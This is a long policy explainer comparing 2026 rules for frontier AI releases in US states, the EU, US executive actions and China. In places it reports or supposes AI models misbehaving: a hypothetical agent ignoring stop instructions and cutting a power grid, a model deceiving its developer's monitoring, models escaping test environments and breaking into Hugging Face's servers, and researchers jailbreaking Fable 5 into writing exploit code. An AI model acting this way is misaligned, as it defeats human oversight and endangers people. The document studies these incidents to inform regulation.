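Each company writes its own framework, and no state official approves it. The framework is binding because SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" it. Suppose the example company's framework promises that two outside groups will each test a new model for four weeks before release. SB 53 doesn't require outside testing, but if the company releases the model after three weeks, it breaks the law, and California's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million. The company also breaks the law if it falsely claims to have followed the framework, unless it made the claim reasonably and in good faith.

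A rival might promise to use outside testers only "where appropriate". It could then release a model without any outside testing and probably still comply. The obvious objection to this system is that it rewards vague promises, because a specific commitment creates more legal risk than a loose one. A company that realises it will miss its own standard can also lower the standard and publish its reasons.

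This is a serious weakness, although the laws limit it. A company can't leave out an awkward topic, and if it weakens a commitment it has to defend the change in public. New York's wording is slightly stronger than California's, because the framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic rather than just how it "approaches" it. DIGIT can make further rules, and a new research center at Binghamton University will help it review the frameworks, according to The Paypers.

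*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, identifies how detailed companies' frameworks should be as one of the main choices California faces in implementing SB 53. If the state accepts general statements of intent, companies will have little reason to offer anything more precise.

The Code gives companies less freedom over what to include, and the AI Office can object to a framework it considers inadequate. But the Code also relies heavily on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate". *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in October 2026, is entirely about how to interpret one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. Vagueness is a problem in both systems, but a regulator in the EU has more power to resolve it.

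### Internal use before release

From late 2027 until March 2028, the example company uses the model only internally, perhaps to write code or help with research. The public may not know that the model exists, but every three months the company must send each state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records laws.

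The word "any" may leave a gap, since a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. That company would probably be breaking its own framework, though, because the framework must explain how the company assesses these risks. Developers can also propose a different schedule. In California, the developer chooses a reasonable schedule and tells the state, whereas New York and Illinois must agree to it. New York's current guidance sets quarterly deadlines, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

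The EU does not require a separate quarterly report on internal use. The AI Office should know about the model, because the company had to notify the Commission when the model passed the compute threshold. A signatory must also run lighter tests during development, at points it chose in advance. But the full model report isn't due until release, so state officials may learn about a risk from internal use several months before the AI Office does.

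### What the company reports at release

By release day in March, the company must publish a transparency report in the United States that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and anything else it did to follow its framework. It can put this in an ordinary system card. It may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. The states don't automatically receive the full text.

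The company summarises only the assessments it carried out under its own framework, so if it promised few tests, it has few results to publish. Article 55 of the AI Act addresses this gap more directly by requiring the evaluation itself.

The report for the AI Office is far more detailed. Under the European Commission's Code, the company must explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that conclusion. It must provide all the evaluation results that matter for understanding systemic risk and describe how it ran and scored the tests. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge some of the evidence for themselves. It must also describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and report discoveries that could change the wider risks, such as a much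 more efficient way to train models.

The AI Office receives this report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The office can allow a company acting in good faith to deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but the company must immediately provide an interim version with its main justification. For its most capable models, the company updates the report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is due in less than a month.

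Outside evaluators should also examine the model before release. METR notes that the Code recommends giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days. The company can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

After release, the developer must give independent researchers free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Some of what the AI Office learns in confidence may therefore reach the public through outside researchers.

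The EU requires companies to publish much less than the American state laws do, although it entitles its regulator to more safety information. As with the framework, a company must publish a summary of its model report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Training data is an exception, because Article 53 requires a public summary and the three state laws don't.

The company can be more candid with the AI Office than with the public, but this is useful only if officials have the time and skill to examine what it sends. An understaffed office could learn little more than the public does. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's edition.

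### A serious incident

On 1 June, the company discovers that the model, while working as an agent for a customer, ignored instructions to stop and disabled part of a French power grid. The blackout injured several people. Under the American laws, a loss of control that causes bodily injury is a "critical safety incident", wherever the injury happens. Under EU rules, the blackout is a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

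If the incident still threatens people's lives, the company has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. It must report to the AI Office by 3 June, to New York and Illinois by 4 June, and to California by 16 June. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period begins once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't postpone its report until it has finished investigating.

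The states require only a short report with the date, a plain description and the reasons the incident qualifies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the AI Office gets the chain of events, the harm, the model's role, the root cause and the company's response. The company sends the office updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

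The company might have to report other incidents on only one side of the Atlantic. If thieves copy the model's weights but nobody gets hurt, the theft isn't a critical safety incident in any of the three states, but the Code gives the company five days to report it. If the model instead deceives the company's monitoring outside a test, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk but hasn't yet caused harm, the states require a report. The deception doesn't obviously fit any of the Code's categories of serious incident, although the company might still have to update its model report.

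The difference between American publication and European confidentiality largely disappears for incident reports. The states exempt these reports from public-records laws and instead publish annual summaries without company names, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The EU's AI Office must also protect confidential information. The public may not find out which model was involved in an incident unless the company, a victim or a journalist reveals what happened.

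### Whistleblowers and auditors

Most of this information comes from the company, so officials also need ways to discover what it left out, such as reports from employees. California gives special protection to employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, even if nobody has broken the law. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on its investigation. METR points out that California's general labor law protects all employees in the state who report violations of SB 53.

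Illinois has similar protections, and METR thinks a related change to the state's Whistleblower Act may even cover disclosures to the press. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. In the EU, a separate directive protects employees whose contracts fall under EU law, and the AI Office runs an online reporting tool. The Code mentions non-retaliation only as an example of a healthy risk culture.

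From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, a duty with no counterpart in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and it can restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the company's premises.

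The auditor sees unredacted material and reports whether the company has substantially complied, where it departed from the rules and how well its internal controls work. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state also receives the redacted copy.

The audit covers procedure, and the auditor doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe. If a company promises four weeks of outside testing in its framework, the auditor can check that the testing lasted four weeks but needn't judge whether the tests were any good. There is much less to check if the company promises testing "where appropriate". The audit therefore makes it harder for companies to break specific promises unnoticed, but it does little about vague ones and may give companies another reason to prefer them.

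### Fines and recalls

In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review. For the example company, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of annual revenue. Even ten repeat violations in New York, at $3 million each, would cost it 0.15% of annual revenue.

In the EU, the maximum fine for a model developer is 3% of worldwide turnover, which is $600 million for this company. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to use its powers to demand documents, evaluate a model, require a company to fix problems and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can also call on a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a company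 that refuses. None of the three state laws gives officials a similar power, so under those laws the company could pay a fine for a missing safety report and keep selling the model.

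## How does the US government influence releases without a licensing law?

In June 2026, a US export control forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The same month, OpenAI agreed to a US government request to withhold a new model series from most customers for about two weeks.

| 2026 | Government action | Company decision | How long | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spring** | Reported refusal to let Anthropic widen access to Mythos | Access reportedly stayed narrower than Anthropic wanted | Unclear | None made public |
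| **2 June** | Executive Order 14409 | No immediate change | No end date | President's authority over agencies; doesn't bind companies |
| **12 June** | Export control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic switched both off for everyone | 19 days for Fable 5; 14 for the first Mythos 5 users | Export-control law |
| **Late June** | Request about GPT-5.6 | OpenAI began with around 20 companies | About two weeks | None needed for a request |
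| **August** | Confidential review framework | OpenAI submitted its Astra model | No delay made public | No statute named |
| **29 September** | White House accord | Six executives promised controls and audits | No end date | Not enforceable |

### From Mythos to the executive order

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic offered them only to selected organisations, for defensive work. When it wanted to give more organisations access, the White House reportedly refused. No order has been published, so the legal basis for the refusal, if any, is unclear.

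Meanwhile, officials were arguing over a formal process. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, President Trump shelved a first version of the order, then signed a scaled-back one less than two weeks later. The main change cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives instructions only to federal agencies, not to companies. The agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can ask whether a model it is building will be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days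 before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although WIRED and other outlets describe them as 30 days before public release. The public may have to wait longer, since the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon wouldn't make a model a covered frontier model.

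The order's disclaimer of any licensing requirement limits only what agencies can do under that section, and another clause leaves their existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards, while a small number of partners received Mythos 5, which had fewer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

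After the government learned of the Amazon report, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security barred foreign nationals from both models on 12 June. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the nonprofit's lawsuit to make the government's review rules public. The complaint also says that no one had ever used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* describes the control as a license requirement, so Anthropic would have needed permission before serving any foreign national.

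Anthropic later confirmed that it shut out everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking access from other countries would have missed foreign nationals in the US and shut out Americans abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality. If companies build such controls, a similar order could have a much narrower effect.

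Whether Fable 5 was dangerous enough to justify the order is disputed. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit code. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank. But an anonymous White House official told Politico that the government had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls only when that failed.

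Anthropic has an obvious interest in promoting its own version. But anyone with access to the other models and the Amazon report could check its comparison, while the government hasn't published its evidence, so Anthropic's case looks stronger on the technical question. But the official's complaint is about how the company behaved when the government raised the problem, which outsiders can't judge.

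### The terms of restoration

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. Four days later it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before, and those requests then go to an older model. The export control almost certainly caused this change, since Anthropic considered the newly blocked behavior routine defensive work.

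Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter. According to the Atlantic Council's summary, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Only approved American organisations would have access to Mythos 5. The limit on Mythos 5 therefore continued after the export control ended, as part of a private agreement.

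### OpenAI's limited release

As OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. According to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to make sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

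OpenAI's preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol began on 26 June with around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved their participation, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that OpenAI had told the government about their participation. If Axios is right, officials could veto individual customers.

De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* that the restricted phase lasted two weeks. The request may not account for all of that time, because OpenAI also gave a safety reason for a phased release, saying that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model. But the preview covered the whole GPT-5.6 series, including Terra, which OpenAI described as comparable to its existing GPT-5.5, so concern about new capabilities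 is a poor explanation for holding that model back.

### Why comply with a request?

OpenAI could legally have refused. It said it agreed because this was the strongest path to broader availability within weeks, which suggests it expected a refusal to cause a longer delay. De Mooy suspects that AI companies in general have made the same calculation.

An example with partly invented numbers shows when a company might comply. Suppose complying delays most sales by 14 days, and refusing risks a 19-day shutdown like Anthropic's. If every lost day costs the same, the company should comply only if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 14/19, or 74%. But a shutdown interrupts customers who already depend on the model, so each day of it probably costs more than a day's delay. If it costs three times as much, the company should comply once the chance exceeds 14/57, or about 25%. An estimate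 that high would have been plausible two weeks after the Fable 5 order.

But fear of an order can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, according to Axios. Developers also deal with the government as customers and contractors, and the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. Cooperating may also let a company influence the rules, and OpenAI said it was helping to develop the framework.

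Some companies also agree with the aim. Anthropic objected to the June order but said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute.

### Testing agreements and a secret framework

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, as it was already doing with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. CAISI evaluates models but has no authority to restrict them.

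The commitments Anthropic published on 30 June are an example of what a developer provides to the government. Anthropic gives officials early access to a model and its safeguards when the model materially advances capabilities relevant to national security. It assigns technical staff to work with them and supplies a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. It also notifies officials of significant ways around its safeguards and shows them its reports on misuse before publication. None of these commitments gives the government a veto over a release, although Lutnick's condition that Anthropic coordinate on future models is vague enough to allow one.

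The public received less information as the government gained more access. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that the White House also had CAISI take down its announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Some officials saw this as Cairncross trying to gain control over testing.

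The administration finished the framework by the start of August. On 4 August it met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, officials told the companies that the framework would stay private, even though it isn't classified.

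Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government soon produced 132 pages but redacted nearly everything of interest. In early November, Cairncross's office declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) notes that even the list of covered models is unknown. It is also unclear whether developers can still share models with foreign governments. This matters because Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

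The best-documented later case is OpenAI's Astra. In early September Altman said the company had submitted it for review and that the process was "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place, so outsiders can't count the reviews or measure the delays. Even a review that takes the full 30 days might not delay a release, because the company can finish its own tests at the same time.

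### The accord on super intelligence

In July, OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. After this and other incidents, Trump gathered technology executives at the White House on 29 September and presented a one-page accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but didn't sign.

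A company that follows the accord monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and the chance that a model hacks into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator each check that this monitoring works. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Its four layers of control don't give the government early access to models or a say over release dates. They also don't include a promise like the one companies made at Seoul to hold back a dangerous model. The outside auditor is the most substantial addition to what California and New York require. The signatories left open the possibility of the measures becoming law.

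### Is informal control a good substitute for a law?

The best argument for this arrangement is speed. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, and Congress has yet to pass a law on frontier releases. The Commerce Department acted three days after Anthropic released Fable 5. Secrecy also has some value, because officials can test a model on attack methods they don't want to reveal, and developers can't train their models to pass tests they haven't seen.

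Frontier models also pose real security risks. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, an investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 AI agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. Those agents were still in internal testing, so a review shortly before release may come too late to prevent a similar incident.

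De Mooy accepts that reviewing such models is reasonable but disagrees that the criteria must be secret. Export rules on encryption long stated publicly which key lengths they covered, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The NSA could similarly publish which kinds of cyber capability trigger a review. Without published criteria, a developer can't tell what will get its model suspended. Anthropic warned that applying the standard behind the June order to everyone would halt practically all new frontier releases.

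Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* objects instead that secrecy defeats the purpose of an outside review, which is to give people a reason to trust a model. People may suspect that a company got approval through political connections.

Secrecy also makes unequal treatment harder to detect. Semafor reports concern in the industry that companies outside the August briefing won't volunteer for review because they know too little about it. De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations have early access to models, with no published criteria for joining them. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as covering models whose code isn't public, which would exempt open-weight rivals. The briefing may well have included few companies because only a few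 build models this capable, but nobody can confirm that without knowing the threshold.

A company that thinks officials have made a mistake has few ways to challenge them. The executive order creates no rights that companies can enforce in court, and a company that has formally agreed to a request has little to appeal against. Export controls are binding, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts them from most of the usual court review of agency decisions. Constitutional claims are still possible. De Mooy points out that a president can't create a mandatory licensing system by executive order without authority from Congress, and Heath (2026) criticises the order for avoiding ordinary rulemaking in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*.

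Free speech is a less certain ground for a legal challenge. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that export controls on encryption source code violated the First Amendment, but the court withdrew the ruling for a rehearing, and the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide. Courts haven't settled whether running a model for customers counts as speech. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials can't coerce private parties to suppress views the officials dislike, but a developer would have trouble using that case against a restriction based on what its model can do to computer networks.

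The Atlantic Council proposes that Congress keep emergency powers but add conditions. CAISI would evaluate models, and the Commerce Department could restrict one only after a written CAISI finding. To suspend a model already in public use, the government would need a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and would have to send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. Companies may tell CAISI less if what they share can lead to a ban, so the proposal would keep the thresholds for review independent of what companies volunteer. The June order lasted only 18 days and would have met the time limit, but the government would have had much more trouble producing the written finding if, as Anthropic found, older models could do the same things.

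## What does China require before a model is released at home or abroad?

Unlike the American reviews, China's pre-release procedure has a published legal basis and a published test. Since August 2023, companies have had to file a public chatbot with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before they launch it in China. The test mostly concerns political and social content. In October 2026 the government also proposed export licences for the weights of the most capable models. This matters well beyond China, because Chinese companies build practically all of the up-to-date open-weight language models, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*

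### Which services have to file

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in effect since 15 August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), a guide for foreign companies by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains that the Measures don't apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public. A Chinese developer can therefore use a new model internally for months without filing anything, whereas California requires summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

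It is unclear whether selling a service to businesses counts as offering it to "the public". Some lawyers argue that it doesn't if the service is for a fixed group of corporate clients who use it only internally. Others think selling a standard product to any company that wants it probably does count.

A service offered to the public needs a safety assessment and a filing if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any chatbot. If an app only calls a model that another company has already filed, its provider can use a lighter registration with the local regulator. A foreign company has to file through a legal entity in China. Siemens filed its own model this way in December 2025, while Mercedes-Benz and Volvo built their car assistants on ByteDance's models.

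### One chatbot's filing

Suppose a start-up has trained its own model and wants to launch a free chatbot. It tests the chatbot against the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but the regulator uses it to judge filings.

Before using a source of training data, the start-up's staff check a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. They then check the finished dataset, first by hand and then with software. To test the chatbot, they write at least 2,000 questions that cover every risk in the standard. They also write at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer.

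| Test | Minimum sample | Required result | Most failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training data, checked by people** | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable | 160 items |
| **Training data, checked by software** | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable | 2% of the sample |
| **Chatbot's answers** | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 answers |
| **Questions it should refuse** | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% | 15 answered |
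| **Questions it should answer** | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% | 15 refused |

In the last test, the chatbot has to answer nearly all the questions, which cover subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups. This stops the start-up from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything sensitive.

The results depend partly on chance. A chatbot that answers 7% of all forbidden questions ought to fail, but it has roughly a one-in-ten chance of passing by answering 15 or fewer in a sample of 300. The start-up runs these tests itself, so it could draw another sample and try again.

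The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) also runs its own tests before a chatbot can launch. A company sends its self-assessment, test questions, data-labelling rules and list of blocked keywords to the CAC's provincial office. Officials ask the chatbot their own questions, and the central CAC then conducts a further review. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI had all gone through such reviews. One company in Hangzhou failed the first time without a clear explanation, asked other companies what to change, and passed after several months. The published pass rates are therefore a minimum, and a company that meets them may still not know when it can launch.

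Once the chatbot passes, the CAC adds it to a public list. Other companies can then build apps on the model, but they must display its name and filing number.

The start-up also has to label what the chatbot produces. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to put visible or audible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden labels in the metadata of files. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must first explain the user's responsibilities and then keep a record for at least six months. Social media platforms have to check the metadata and tell users when a post contains AI-generated material.

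### Political content and severe risks

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion, promoting separatism or spreading false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest concern commercial misconduct, other people's rights (including privacy), and inaccurate or unreliable answers. The refusal test covers only the 17 political and discrimination risks.

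None of the 31 risks is specifically about biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A question about making a bomb could fit under terrorism, but the standard doesn't require the start-up to measure whether its model gives an expert more help than a search engine would. It also doesn't include a test for whether a model can break into a computer network or evade its developer's monitoring. A chatbot could pass every test in the table and still be dangerous in the ways that concern California and the EU.

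The government body that wrote the standard also has an AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, that discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to create nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the framework is guidance, and a company doesn't have to publish test results to follow it.

The public learns very little about a model from its filing. The CAC publishes the names of the service and its provider but keeps the self-assessment confidential. This resembles the EU's confidential model reports, except that Chinese officials receive much more evidence about forbidden speech than about catastrophic risks.

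### What Chinese developers publish about severe risks

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by an industry association, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for severe threats, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. Unlike the Seoul pledge, the commitments don't include a promise to name a level of risk at which a company would stop developing or releasing a model.

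Few published documents followed. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave DeepSeek and Z.ai a D and Alibaba a D−. Meta and xAI also got a D, while Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, so the gap is partly between the highest-scoring American companies and everyone else.

In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published the closest Chinese counterpart to an American safety framework. It sets warning levels and red lines for risks including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. DeepSeek added a safety evaluation to its R1 paper when *Nature* published it that September. The company rated the model's own safety as moderate and acknowledged that people can remove the safeguards from open weights. But the paper appeared eight months after the weights, so nobody could use it to decide whether to release them.

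By late 2026 companies were saying more about cyber risks. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Tencent reduced the offensive cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August.

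These are real precautions, especially for models with open weights. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, thinks removing offensive material from the training data balances cost and effectiveness well but isn't a complete solution. Outsiders have also found problems unrelated to training data. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, the model broke out of the test environment, though it didn't try to attack other companies' websites.

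### The export proposal of October 2026

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Beijing added algorithms in 2020, after President Trump threatened to ban TikTok, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). It added several battery technologies in July 2025, and CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) translates the current version into English.

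On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed another 40 entries in Announcement 48, 23 of which concern AI. The draft would prohibit the export of six of these AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's analysis, *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

The licence requirement most relevant to frontier models covers their "core technology". This includes weights, important checkpoints (saved versions from during training), source code, architecture designs, and methods for making training or use more efficient. A model is covered if it meets any one of three tests:

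- its developer used at least 10^26 FLOPs of computing power;
- it has at least two trillion parameters; or
- it ranks in the global top ten at the time of export.

The last test is very broad. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, notes that the ranking could be for overall performance, a specialised ability, how often people use the model, safety or training efficiency. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, and existing leaderboards often rank models differently.

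Training data can also bring a model under the rules. The draft would ban the export of models trained on "core data", which could do particularly serious harm to the country if it leaked. Models trained on less sensitive "important data" would need a licence unless the data is lawfully public or makes up no more than 0.1% of the total and the company meets some other conditions. A company might need a licence to send the weights abroad even if the data never leaves China.

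The other prohibited technologies include AI for generating and disguising malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Agents built for use in such systems are also prohibited. Tools that help people find software vulnerabilities would need a licence if they pass certain benchmarks, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

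### Which kinds of access need a licence?

The proposed rules depend on whether the technology itself leaves China. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) sets out how the Commerce Ministry would treat a restricted model in different situations:

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| **Lets foreign customers use the model online** | No export licence for the model |
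| **Puts a lightweight version on phones or laptops** | No licence, though the draft doesn't define "lightweight" |
| **Runs it on its own cloud servers abroad** | Licence, possibly automatic |
| **Publishes the weights for the first time** | Licence, with automatic approval proposed |
| **Gives unpublished weights to a foreign customer** | Licence |
| **Shares weights that are already public** | Outside the rules |

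The exemption for public weights doesn't help a company publish a new model, because the new model's weights aren't public yet. Automatic approval is meant to solve this, but the ministries haven't explained how it would work. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, points out that China has no established procedure for automatically licensing technology exports. Colville writes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that an automatic licence to import goods usually takes ten working days.

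A wait of that length would be about as long as OpenAI's delay with GPT-5.6. It would be inconvenient but wouldn't much change how a company competes. The more serious concern is that officials could later use the same procedure to delay or block a release. Colville thinks monitoring is the priority for now, but recognises that the licence would give the ministries this leverage.

Transpacifica argues that the Chinese government already had the authority to limit open-weight releases before the draft, so its decision not to do so suggested that officials weren't worried enough about the security risks to use it. The draft would make that authority easier to use and give companies a clearer idea of when to expect the government to use it.

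### Why propose export controls now?

The Commerce Ministry says the controls are mainly meant to stop hostile groups from using AI against sensitive systems and to keep AI under human control. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces its explanation in full. The ministry also says it wants to encourage open-source development, which is the reason for the automatic licences. It describes the controls as similar to those of other major economies and denies that they target any particular country.

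ChinaTalk sees the protection of intellectual property as another important motive. This better explains some of the entries, such as AI chip design and the technology for connecting more than 10,000 AI chips, which have no obvious use in a cyberattack. It also fits the exemption for online access to frontier models, which lets foreign customers use a model's dangerous abilities but not study its weights. If the rule were meant only to prevent misuse, there would be less reason to exempt online access completely. However, a company can monitor online users and cut them off, so the exemption also makes some sense for security.

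Meta's deal to buy Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, may also have influenced the draft. Meta agreed to the deal in December 2025, but Chinese authorities had it reversed after a security review. Under the proposed system, officials could require an export licence for a similar sale if the technology was on the list, without having to rely on their powers to review investments.

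### Registration and the end of the consultation

The licence rules are still only a proposal, but since 16 October companies have had to register exports of all the listed technologies, including exports already under way on that date. A company must register when it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, authorises foreign use of it, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can require registration in other situations too.

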